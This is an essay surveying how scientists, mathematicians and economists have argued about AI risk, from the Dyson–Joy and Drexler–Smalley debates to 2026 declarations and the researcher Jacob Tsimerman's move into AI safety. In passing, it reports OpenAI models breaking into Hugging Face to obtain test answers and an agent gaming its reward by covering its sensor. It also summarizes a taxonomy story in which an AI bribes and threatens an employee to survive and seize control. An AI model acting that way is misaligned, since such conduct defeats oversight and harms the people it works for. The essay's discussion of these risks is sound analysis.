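Dyson argued against what he called the precautionary view, which forbids any action that adds to the risk of a major disaster, whatever is lost by forbidding it. He wanted to weigh risks against benefits, and to count the loss of freedom as a harm of bans. His main evidence was that biologists had regulated themselves since the 1970s without serious harm to public health. He also praised President Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons, although the Soviet Union later broke the treaty that followed. Joy had used the same decision as his model of relinquishment. The two men therefore disagreed less than a staged debate made it seem, since both supported bans on weapons and differed over bans on knowledge.

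Freeman Dyson argued against banning research in advance by citing John Milton, who in 1644 asked the English Parliament not to license books before publication. Parliament had reason to be afraid, because religious books had helped to start wars. Milton proposed punishing harmful books "thereafter", once they had done damage, and Dyson suggested reading "experiment" where Milton wrote "book". This only works if somebody is left to do the punishing. Bill Joy had already warned that people who try every other option first may find that it is too late to choose the right one. Dyson called the dangers of 1644 "equally irreversible", which is true for the people who died in those wars, but England survived. His case for counting the costs of a ban is therefore much stronger than his case for waiting until harm appears.

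### A machine that chemistry rules out

Part of Joy's alarm came from the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined "assemblers", devices that would build things by putting reactive molecules in precise positions. Some assemblers could build more assemblers, and a runaway population might consume the living world, a scenario known as "gray goo".

Smalley had won the Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon, and was a leading promoter of nanotechnology. He had called self-copying nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy", according to the Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*. The subtitle of his Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001) gives their arrival date as "never". He argued that a machine controlling every atom in a reaction would need many fingers, which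 would be too fat to fit because they are also made of atoms. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one would not let go.

Drexler and Smalley then debated the question in letters published in the magazine Chemical & Engineering News, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Nanotechnology*. Drexler replied that his assemblers had no such fingers. They would hold whole molecules and bring them together, and enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that make proteins) already do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley objected that enzymes work only in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel, silicon or most of what modern technology needs. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, only conveyors and positioning arms that bring molecules together in the right orientation and keep them away from unwanted partners. Smalley wrote that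 if a robot arm pushes two molecules together they will react, but usually in the wrong way, because the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions. He argued that to guide them, the arm would need something very like an enzyme, and therefore water.

Smalley's argument rests more directly on its holder's own expertise than any other in this section. But proving something impossible is very hard, because the proof has to cover designs that nobody has thought of yet. Drexler reminded Smalley of his own remark that when scientists say something is impossible, "they're probably wrong". In 2004 Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim about water, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. In the institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle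 counted five readers' letters for Drexler's idea, one clearly against and two skeptical. But Drexler co-founded the institute, Merkle is an ally, and eight letters are not a representative sample. Smalley did better on timing. In 2000 Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, and it did not come.

Smalley was also not a neutral judge, though this doesn't make his chemistry wrong. He worried that frightening stories would reduce public support for nanotechnology, and he ended the exchange by telling Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children".

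His argument does not apply to the warnings about engineered germs or AI. He accepted that a self-copying machine could work in water, as a life form with all the weaknesses of one, and an engineered germ is such a life form. Nobody has found a comparable obstacle to AI, and Hawking and his co-authors pointed out in 2014 that physics permits machines that compute better than brains.

### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

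Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, rejects the motives that the warnings attribute to AI. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and pointed out that the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." In his view, humans want power because natural selection shaped them that way, and engineers have no need to build that desire into a machine. He thinks people who expect robots to overthrow their masters are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

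This part of Pinker's case comes from his own field and is a good answer to films about resentful robots, but the more careful version of the warning starts from the same premise. *What I think about What to Think About Machines That Think* (Haggstrom, 2015) quotes the reply that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, made in the same collection of essays. Yudkowsky takes from David Hume the point that no set of facts tells a mind what to prefer, so a very capable machine could prefer almost anything. For example, developers might teach a system what is good by showing it happy, smiling people. At first it would make people smile, and the method would seem to work. Once it was clever enough, it would cover the universe with microscopic smiley faces, without any wish to dominate. Max Tegmark makes a similar point about ants, which people don't hate but would still flood to build a hydroelectric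 dam.

Pinker and Yudkowsky agree that intelligence does not determine a machine's goals. Pinker concludes that a machine is unlikely to have bad goals unless somebody puts them there, while Yudkowsky concludes the same about good goals. Which of them is right depends on how AI systems acquire goals, a question about machine learning, where a psychologist has no special authority. Modern language models complicate Pinker's argument. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including writing by and about alpha males, so natural selection is no longer the only way to get something like human motives.

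Pinker also asked why an AI would ever disable its safeguards. Events since then suggest that it might do so because they can get in the way of a task. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face this year were trying to get the answers to a test. That is far from taking over the world, and philosophers such as Thorstad still have good reasons to doubt that most goals lead there. But it means that an AI's lack of desire for power gives little assurance that it will keep its safeguards.

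The rest of Pinker's essay depends on there being plenty of time. He wrote that human-level AI was "still the standard 15-to-25 years away" and that engineers would add safeguards as they went, as they had with table saws. He also thought a disaster caused by a malicious person was improbable, since an evil genius would need a large, loyal and competent team that avoided detection. Joy's essay contains a counterargument, because he feared that the new technologies would let one person cause such a disaster without a team.

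### Machines as persons

Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, follows the philosopher Karl Popper in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and later essays, holding that knowledge grows when somebody guesses at an explanation and then criticizes the guess. He argues that this ability to create explanations makes somebody a person, whether the mind runs on neurons or silicon. A program that had it would therefore be a person too, and could question any goal its makers gave it. In his view, forcing it to think only approved thoughts would be a kind of slavery and would give it a good reason to rebel. He thinks societies should treat such minds as they treat other people, with education, argument and laws.

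Deutsch's research bears on one step of this argument. He did important work on the principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, which implies that a computer could do whatever a brain does. The definition of a person and the moral conclusion are philosophy, and a reader can accept the physics without accepting either.

Yudkowsky does not think that silicon minds should be slaves to carbon ones forever, but he argues in his essay that even a machine that does its own moral reasoning needs a framework to reason with, which its builders have to supply. People do revise their frameworks all the time, as Deutsch would say, but they start from needs and feelings that they share with other people, and a machine may not share them. Law and education also work partly because no single person is much stronger than everyone else combined. A machine that could copy itself and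 think thousands of times faster than people would strain both, even if it had every right to their protection.

Deutsch's argument also does not address machines that are very capable but not creative in his sense, and recent AI has made it harder to tell which machines are creative in that sense. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro refuted a conjecture in geometry that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Either such a system already has some of the ability that Deutsch reserves for persons, or machines can produce important new knowledge without it.

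### What scientists told Edge in 2015

Pinker and Yudkowsky were both answering the annual question that the website Edge put to well-known thinkers in 2015, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* The collection has 186 responses, and its introduction mentions superintelligence, existential risk and Hawking's fear that AI could end the human race. Everyone who replied was therefore given the warning, but many wrote about something else.

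Several physicists replied that thinking machines were too far off to discuss. Dyson (2015), in the three-sentence *I Could Be Wrong*, did not expect them in the foreseeable future and added that if he was wrong, "as I often am", his thoughts on the question were irrelevant. Haggstrom, a mathematician, found this funny but without substance. In Edge's *Just Other Natural Creatures Of A Natural World*, Carlo Rovelli said that thinking machines were obviously possible, since brains are part of nature, but that existing computers were "immensely far" from thinking and worry was premature. Gershenfeld (2015), in *Yes, But*, argued that new technologies grow exponentially until they hit limits, and the extreme hopes and fears then fade. Harari (2015), in *Thinking about People Who Think like Machines*, doubted the fears of "prominent scientific gurus" and was more concerned about people who think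 like machines.

In *What, Me Worry?*, Krauss (2015) estimated that a computer as powerful as the human mind, built with the electronics of the time, would use more than 10 terawatts, while a brain uses about 10 watts. The gap is a factor of 10¹², or about 40 doublings. The efficiency of computers was doubling roughly every three years, so closing the gap would take about 120 years. Krauss's arithmetic is correct, but he wrongly assumed that a thinking machine must be as energy-efficient as a brain. If its owners gave it 100 megawatts, the amount a large data center uses, the gap would shrink to a factor of 10⁵, which is 17 doublings or about 50 years. Even that would be too long if a machine could do what people do with less computation than Krauss supposed.

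Wilczek took the warning more seriously. In *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he drew on Hume, as Yudkowsky did, and concluded that "incentives, not abstract logic, drive behavior". He argued that armies want machines that are good at noticing and fighting threats, and that a small error in those values produces paranoia and aggression. He thought this was the most plausible way for powerful AI to go wrong, because armies are rich and compete with one another. Krauss also considered machines in command of weapons, but was reassured by redundancy and safeguards.

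The biologist Stuart Kauffman wrote about Turing machines, quantum physics and human choice, and the neurobiologist Leo Chalupa doubted that machines would be capable of abstract thought. The psychologist Alison Gopnik preferred to ask whether machines could learn as well as three-year-olds. Tania Lombrozo, another psychologist, argued against reserving the word "thinking" for what adult humans do. She later wrote that many of the answers, including her own, Kauffman's and the physicist Marcelo Gleiser's, raised the question of what makes humans unique.

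Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 186 engage with the risk argument. Of the 13 physicists, biologists and psychologists named here, Wilczek, Tegmark and Pinker make the goals of a capable machine a central subject. Krauss discusses control but not goals. The sample is small and not random, but it fits Haggstrom's complaint that most people who dismiss an intelligence explosion offer little beyond slogans. He named the economist Robin Hanson as the one notable exception.

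Computer scientists' responses were not obviously better. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015) collects 32 essays by people in computing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks called fears of runaway AI "not even remotely well grounded". Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, divided an intelligence explosion into four steps and said the danger lay in the last, when a system gives resources and the freedom to act to the systems it creates. He thought engineers could easily limit those resources.

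Eleven years later, the weakest answers are those that relied on AI being slow or limited. Chalupa doubted that machines were capable of abstract thought, but the geometry result, which used advanced number theory, contradicts that. Pinker called progress "hype-defyingly slow" and thought the world would probably never have the sustained economic motive to build machines that exceed the human mind. Several of the world's most valuable companies now have that motive. Gershenfeld may yet be right that growth will level off, but it has not done so soon enough to dispel the fears. Rovelli's view that discussion was premature no longer holds.

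Other arguments against the warnings do not depend on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. A ban on research would still have drawbacks, intelligence does not imply a wish to rule, and a machine that was a person would have moral claims on us.

### Two changes of mind

Douglas Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist who trained as a physicist and won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He has also built programs that make analogies, so he is only partly an outsider to AI. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he guessed that no program would beat every human at chess unless it had general intelligence, in which case it might prefer to talk about poetry. He thought machines could match the human mind in principle, but so far in the future that he did not need to worry. In 1997 a computer that could only play chess beat the world champion. Programs that played Go, translated and answered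 hard questions followed, and he lost confidence that machines matching the human mind were so far off.

*Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes him calling AI "terrifying" by 2023 and saying that he thought about it "practically all the time". He was frightened because machines were quickly overtaking the mind he had spent his life trying to explain, not because he had found a new argument about machine goals. His reaction is therefore good evidence that the speed of AI progress badly surprised a thoughtful expert, but weaker evidence about loss of control. It is not clear whether he feels the same in 2026.

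Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, has documented his own change much more fully. In 2008 he argued on his blog that superintelligent machines were possible within a century but less likely than enthusiasts supposed. When Filan (2023) interviewed him, he was spending a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. The success of systems such as ChatGPT had changed his mind about what AI could do, but had not persuaded him that it would kill everyone. He was impatient with colleagues who still claimed there were things AI would never do.

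Aaronson admitted in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that part of his reason was personal. Bullies had tormented him at school for being clever, and the advice to fear a mind because it is alien and smart reminded him of them. He said he would at least like to hear the alien's side of the story, a view close to Deutsch's.

Aaronson also argued against a premise that Pinker and Yudkowsky share, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He accepted that a brilliant machine devoted to paperclips is possible, but thought it would take some effort to produce one, because the machine would have to master moral philosophy to deceive people, yet never apply it to itself. He argued that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, and pointed to the Second World War, in which the more moral side attracted more of the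 best scientists and won.

The war is weak evidence for this. Fear of persecution drove many of those scientists to the Allies, and the winners also had more factories and oil. Education also works on people who already care somewhat about others. One reader replied under the essay that an AI might learn moral rules as facts without caring about them. Still, today's systems learn their goals and their knowledge largely from the same human writing, so the two may be less separable in them than in an imaginary paperclip machine. Researchers can test this idea, which is the most promising part of his case.

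Aaronson put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 percent, and gave a similar or higher chance that it would help to save humanity. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, later explained where the number came from. He had taken the geometric mean of what his friends who worry about AI would consider sane, about 50 percent, and what his other friends would, about 0.1 percent:

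√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022.

He was joking, which is a reason to be cautious about quoting the figure as an expert's estimate. He favored going ahead with AI research "with extreme caution", and a reader asked how that differed from regular caution. A few weeks later, in *Quips are what I've got*, Aaronson said that he had no belief system for deciding whether to pause AI.

By 2026 Aaronson was thinking mainly about the speed of AI. Aaronson (2026) announced in February that he would host a talk by Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The invitation suggests he wanted his students to hear the strongest version of a view he had resisted, though it was not an endorsement. His later post, *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, describes graduate students coming to his office with news of the geometry result, "morose" about their future. He wrote that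 AI mathematics was now over the top of the rollercoaster, and that he did not know whether to hope or dread that the great open problems would fall too. Human mathematicians might be left choosing questions and trying to understand the machines' answers. He allowed that AI might still hit a wall, and expected to find out before long. The post expresses a fear that people will have nothing important left to do, rather than a fear of extinction, and this troubles many scientists who give the extinction warning little thought.

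## Mathematicians and economists who respond first to the threat to their own fields

Scott Aaronson's fear that people will have nothing important left to do is now common among mathematicians, and in 2026 they began to organize around it. A group of them published a declaration on AI in mathematics in June, and 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, published a blunter one in September. Between the two declarations, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a warning about AI and the economy. All these people take powerful AI seriously, but their first concern is harm to knowledge, training and work, and none of the three texts mentions human extinction.

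There is a good argument for putting threats to their own fields first. The harms have already started, and the signatories know more about them than almost anybody else. Scientific American reports that journal editors receive more AI proofs than they can check, and that language models repeat people's ideas without credit. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the publishing committee of the International Mathematical Union (IMU), told the magazine that AI's benefits were becoming small compared with "the huge mess around it". She knows the state of mathematical publishing first-hand, whereas a cosmologist who warns about superintelligence has to rely on specialists to know how training shapes a system's goals. Mathematicians also run their own journals, hiring committees and prizes, so they can fix some of these problems without waiting for a government.

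### The Leiden Declaration

The June declaration grew out of a September 2025 conference at Leiden University of about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. Sixteen people then spent eight months on the text, which Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) published on 2 June as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, with the IMU's endorsement. The declaration lists five values of mathematical research, five threats to them, and many recommendations, some of which appear here beside the threats they would reduce.

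| Value | Threat | A recommendation that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and explain why something is true | AI produces plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs | Disclose the use of AI, and supply formal proofs where feasible |
| Authors take credit and responsibility for their results | Models trained on published work often fail to cite it | Make an effort to find and credit the human sources |
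| Anyone can check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Rewards for using AI put researchers without access to it at a disadvantage | Consider whether small or non-proprietary tools would do |
| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper | Insist on peer-reviewed publication |
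| Mathematicians choose their own questions and build up understanding | Questions that suit automation may crowd out deeper ones | Support public laboratories that are independent of industry |

The working group also explained why AI companies care about mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof, one written in a fully precise language, without human help, so a company can generate vast numbers of problems and use the checks as feedback for training. If automatic checking is the main reason AI has improved so fast at proving theorems, its progress there may overstate how much it has improved at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

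More than 130 people had signed by the time of publication, according to Gizmodo. Nine days later, Harris (2026) counted more than 2,100 signatures in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, and the list has since reached at least 2,616.

The group also named harms beyond its own field, including warfare, mass surveillance, political disruption and environmental damage, and warned that mathematicians who do nothing risk becoming complicit. These are all harms that people cause by using or building AI, and the list does not include a system that escapes human control. The group's advice to governments, "Don't believe the hype", may help explain this omission, since anyone who thinks companies exaggerate what their systems can do is likely to see talk of superintelligence as more exaggeration. The advice was sound about the companies' motives but a poor guide to what their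 systems could do, since an OpenAI model solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics three months later.

### Terence Tao on what mathematics is for

Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, gives the most careful account of what mathematics could lose. His essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) is based on his July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. In it, he sets aside the argument over how good AI will get and asks readers to suppose that it will soon manage a reasonable share of research-level tasks, and to consider what mathematicians would then want from research.

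There was already good evidence for the supposition. In a project called First Proof, mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had never posted online, and four AI systems attempted them. For seven of the ten problems, expert referees accepted a solution from at least one system. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

Mathematicians want to solve problems, build theories, understand the world, train students and make beautiful things. Until now these goals have usually advanced together. Solving a hard problem often required a new technique, which attracted other researchers and eventually reached the textbooks, so the field could count solved problems and assume that the rest would follow. Tao worries about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. He thinks AI is especially likely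 to trigger it because AI companies profit from achievements that are easy to quote, and because generative systems optimize for output that looks satisfactory. This makes the systems good at scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure.

Tao then rewrites the goal of problem solving until it has five stages: mathematicians generate a proof, verify it, explain it clearly, digest and accept it as a community, and work it into the standard theory that students learn. A chain like this can deliver results only as fast as its slowest stage:

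finished results per year = min(r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄, r₅),

where each r is the number of results that one stage can handle in a year. Suppose that mathematicians can fully absorb 100 results a year, and that AI raises the number of proofs from 120 to 10,000. The field still absorbs 100, and the other 9,900 pile up. Checking proofs by computer speeds up verification, but it does nothing for the slow human work of digesting them. Tao calls the result "proof indigestion".

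Better writing by AI would not entirely solve this problem. Human authors leave signs of where they had difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to judge where to slow down. An AI that removes them may produce a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from". Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result without being able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

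Something similar has happened without AI. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* retells the mathematician William Thurston's account of his early career, when he proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, but did much less well at explaining the ideas behind them. Other mathematicians left the subject, and it died. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto is more hopeful. He imagines a library that holds a proof of every theorem, with guides who can explain each one, and thinks mathematicians would be delighted and get straight to work. The main difference is that Litt's library has guides to explain the proofs. If AI learns to explain as well as it proves, much of the backlog could clear, provided somebody still pays people to understand mathematics.

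Tao's argument resembles one step of the extinction warning. A company that is rewarded for solving famous problems may, like the tomato-watering agent that put a bucket over its head, pursue a stand-in for what people wanted and neglect the understanding that solutions used to bring. But mathematicians can notice the mistake and change what they reward, whereas the extinction warning is about systems that nobody can correct any longer. Tao did not discuss such systems, and in a footnote he set aside AI's effects outside mathematics as too vast a topic for the essay.

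### The Fields Medalists' declaration

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of copying an unusual approach that he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

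Tao had been publicly hopeful about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reports that the day after the announcement Tao wrote on his blog that companies were "increasingly focused on the race to develop extremely powerful, autonomous AI technologies", regardless of the technologies' value to society. Two days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration with 24 other medalists, from Pierre Deligne, who won in 1978, to Yu Deng, who had won seven weeks before. The declaration came out of a week of discussion, and Tao regretted not having time to consult more widely.

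In AI research, "alignment" usually means making a system's goals match what people want. The medalists applied the word to companies, whose goals they called "severely misaligned" with those of mathematicians. They wrote that solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught. A company that rushes out an answer leaves no time to write it up properly or credit earlier work, and ideas that no mathematician takes up never really become part of the subject. OpenAI's behavior fits this description quite well. According to Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026), it spent $15–20 million on computing for a problem with a $1 million prize, prompted by rumors that Anthropic had already solved it.

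The medalists did not mention extinction or loss of control, although many people were talking about both that week. A researcher's resignation from Anthropic had just set off what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called an online panic, as millions of people discovered that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, or far higher. The medalists wrote that the outcome for their field depends largely on the decisions of "the humans in control of this new technology", whereas the extinction warning is that there may be no humans in control of it. Some of the 25 may fear that too, but a text that 25 people have to agree on within a week will probably leave out whatever they disagree about.

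Truthout approves of the focus on companies. It argues that talk of AI destroying humanity lets them "launder responsibility" for their own choices, and it cites the break-in at Hugging Face, noting that OpenAI had disabled the models' safeguards before the test and was not using its routine monitoring. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI, but it does not count against the extinction warning, because a company's carelessness is one obvious way people could lose control of a powerful system.

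More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, and two more medalists joined later that month. Timothy Gowers, another medalist, explained publicly why he had not. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply from M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, who agreed that mathematics is about understanding. But Doğan wrote that universities have rewarded the production of papers for decades, and that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming extremely efficient at it. Pachter (2026) similarly complained in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* that the profession has not nurtured its students and ideas with the care that the medalists claim. Both critics have a point about the profession's record, but that record strengthens the medalists' case in one respect, because much faster production will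 make the damage worse if the field was already rewarding the wrong thing.

The other reply, by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, disputed the main claim. Nguyen pointed out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have not fully digested, and that nobody mourns the old skill of finding longitude now that satellites do it. The comparison works for results that people only want to use, but it is weaker where working out the answer was also how people learned to ask the next question. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, starts from the premise that human beings cannot achieve any goal of mathematics unless they have the chance to study it. Nguyen's argument does hold for some mathematicians who, as the guide acknowledges, care above all that the truth comes out, whoever or whatever finds it.

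### Economists and "We Must Act Now"

The economists' statement also treats AI as something people can steer. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford organized it with Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, and they released it on 13 July 2026 with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later it had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

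The signatories warn that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They mention large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards as possible results. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such a change and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI toward complementing people. The text is only a few sentences long and proposes no specific policy and gives no probabilities.

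Job losses are within economists' expertise, but the signatories' main message is that they do not understand what is coming. Cunningham said that "we are driving in the fog", and Fortune (2026) described the statement as an admission that the profession is flying blind. This makes the economists' case less direct than that of the mathematicians, who were describing something that had already begun. Their testimony is still useful, because if the people who study labor markets cannot say how AI will affect those markets, confident forecasts deserve little trust, whether reassuring or alarming.

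Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, was long the best-known skeptic about AI's economic effects. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1 percent over ten years. Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic, thinks societies may have only a few years to adapt. The list also includes Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right. The Standard's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* names senior figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

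Such different people could all sign because the statement is full of "may" and "could". Acemoglu's explanation was that companies chasing artificial general intelligence are in effect trying to push people out of "meaningful work", and that AI needs redirecting. A person can object to that agenda without expecting it to succeed soon, so the signature does not show that Acemoglu has changed his mind about the speed of AI. The statement does not mention extinction, but signing it does not show indifference to the larger dangers, because Acemoglu had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence nine months earlier.

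John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution ridiculed the idea that policymakers should act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and thought that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. This is Freeman Dyson's argument about the harm of saying no, applied to an entire economy. Korinek's reply, in effect, is that steam gave societies decades to adapt, so waiting for certainty about AI means acting too late. That is a reasonable answer to the case for waiting, but it does not address Cochrane's doubt that governments would steer well, and the statement contains no policy that could test that doubt.

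### Jacob Tsimerman

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, fears for his profession as much as any of these signatories, but he also thinks humanity's survival is at stake and has changed his work because of it. He long doubted that AI would become very strong. Znews' *Thấy gì khi siêu sao làng Toán học đầu quân* (2026) reports that he changed his mind when he tried ChatGPT in 2022 and wondered why a program that could talk about chocolate and write poems should not write equations as well. The next year he signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.

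Many people who hear that warning ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, set out to answer them. Andrew Critch is an AI safety researcher at Berkeley. They sorted the ways in which AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all people by asking who, if anyone, intended to kill, and told a story for each:

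- **Nobody.** Robots take over the economy and gain legal rights. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines become more profitable than farming, and most people starve.
- **States.** Countries program their drone fleets to retaliate automatically when a rival crosses a line. One violation sets off another until the war is global.
- **Institutions.** Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases a pathogen after secretly making a vaccine for its staff.
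- **Individuals.** Terrorists rehearse the attack in a simulated world until they have worked out every problem.
- **AI itself.** A social media system that wants to survive bribes and frightens an employee into handing over a more general AI, and the two take control. Much later, when machines can run the economy alone, they use the remaining people as raw material.

The list is complete because either somebody means to kill or nobody does, and a case that fits several categories goes into the first of them. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, and they write that none of these futures is inevitable. They also offer no remedies, because choosing among remedies raises political questions about who should hold the power to prevent disaster. In each story, a good deal has to go wrong without anybody managing to reverse it. Only the last story requires a machine with its own intent to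 kill, so Steven Pinker's common objection that intelligent machines need not want to dominate does not rule out the other four.

In a 2026 interview, Tsimerman said there was "a good chance" that AI would lead to human extinction. He said he would support a total pause but doubted it would happen. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that he expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because he might be preparing them for a career that will not exist.

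On 23 July 2026 Tsimerman received the Fields Medal in Philadelphia and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI that he was using the publicity to direct people into AI safety. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, he thought the best place to work on AI safety was inside a machine learning laboratory. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) summarizes his view that current safety work consists roughly of asking a model to behave, checking whether it does, and stopping there if it behaves for long enough. He wanted controlled tests in which a model cannot take certain actions until some other condition holds, and he admitted that this was much easier to say than to do. He also wanted government and international bodies to examine every model before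 release.

The machine learning professor Luca Ambrogioni joked that Tsimerman's move was "like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". Others suspected that Tsimerman had personal reasons for leaving mathematics. He has said that he loves being the first to solve a hard problem, and AI is spoiling that. This may have made it easier for him to leave, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

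A more serious criticism is that a safety researcher at an AI company may help it build dangerous AI sooner. Several people on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, made this argument about mathematicians in general. One wrote that people there are strongly motivated to believe that things will go better if they do the work themselves. Tsimerman's argument for joining a company was that the systems are there and are hard to study well from outside.

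In September he and Critch instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, a non-profit that is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science and physics. Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, reports that it started with $10 million from the American funder Coefficient Giving and will begin its first research semester in January. This answers part of the criticism because no company employs the researchers, but the institute will work with OpenAI and other laboratories.

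It is unclear how much mathematicians can prove about AI. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behavior. People can still prove properties of particular programs, especially those designed to make proof easier. But a proof covers only the property as it is formally stated, and it is very hard to state precisely what it means for a system to be safe. A working mathematician on LessWrong agreed with a comment that many of the open problems are either ill-defined or intractable.

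Tsimerman speaks about the future of mathematics as an expert, and the Navier–Stokes result has since supported him. His expertise does not extend to the risk of human extinction. AI may be improving faster in mathematics than elsewhere because computers can check the answers, and a system that proves theorems need not have dangerous goals. But Tsimerman has thought more about the danger than almost any other outside scientist, and his view has led him to give up most of the work that made him famous.

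### What other mathematicians think

Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won the medal on the same day, was more optimistic at the same press conference. Deng predicted that AI would help mathematicians rather than replace them. They would come up with new theories and frameworks while AI did some of the technical details, and as AI got stronger "we'll redefine what are technical details". Mathematicians have responded to computers this way before, by no longer counting what machines could do as research. Deng's approach works only as long as there is something AI cannot do, and Tsimerman answered that people first said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would never do research mathematics.

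Seven weeks later AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which belongs to Deng's area, partial differential equations, and Deng signed the medalists' declaration that week. Deng may still expect AI to be a helper and object only to how companies are using it. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another signatory, had said in an interview published in December 2025 that AI was useful mainly for writing and transcription, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics. Nine months later he signed the declaration, which describes systems that solve major outstanding problems.

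Two reports that go beyond the famous names give rather different impressions. For Understanding AI, a journalist interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the Philadelphia congress, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students. To the journalist's surprise, many were optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future. They most commonly used AI to find techniques in unfamiliar parts of the literature. Some had used it to solve part of a larger problem, and a fair number expected it to keep complementing human talent. They worried that AI can now solve the manageable problems on which graduate students used to learn, and that governments may cut funding if voters believe machines can do the job. Early-career mathematicians were generally more anxious.

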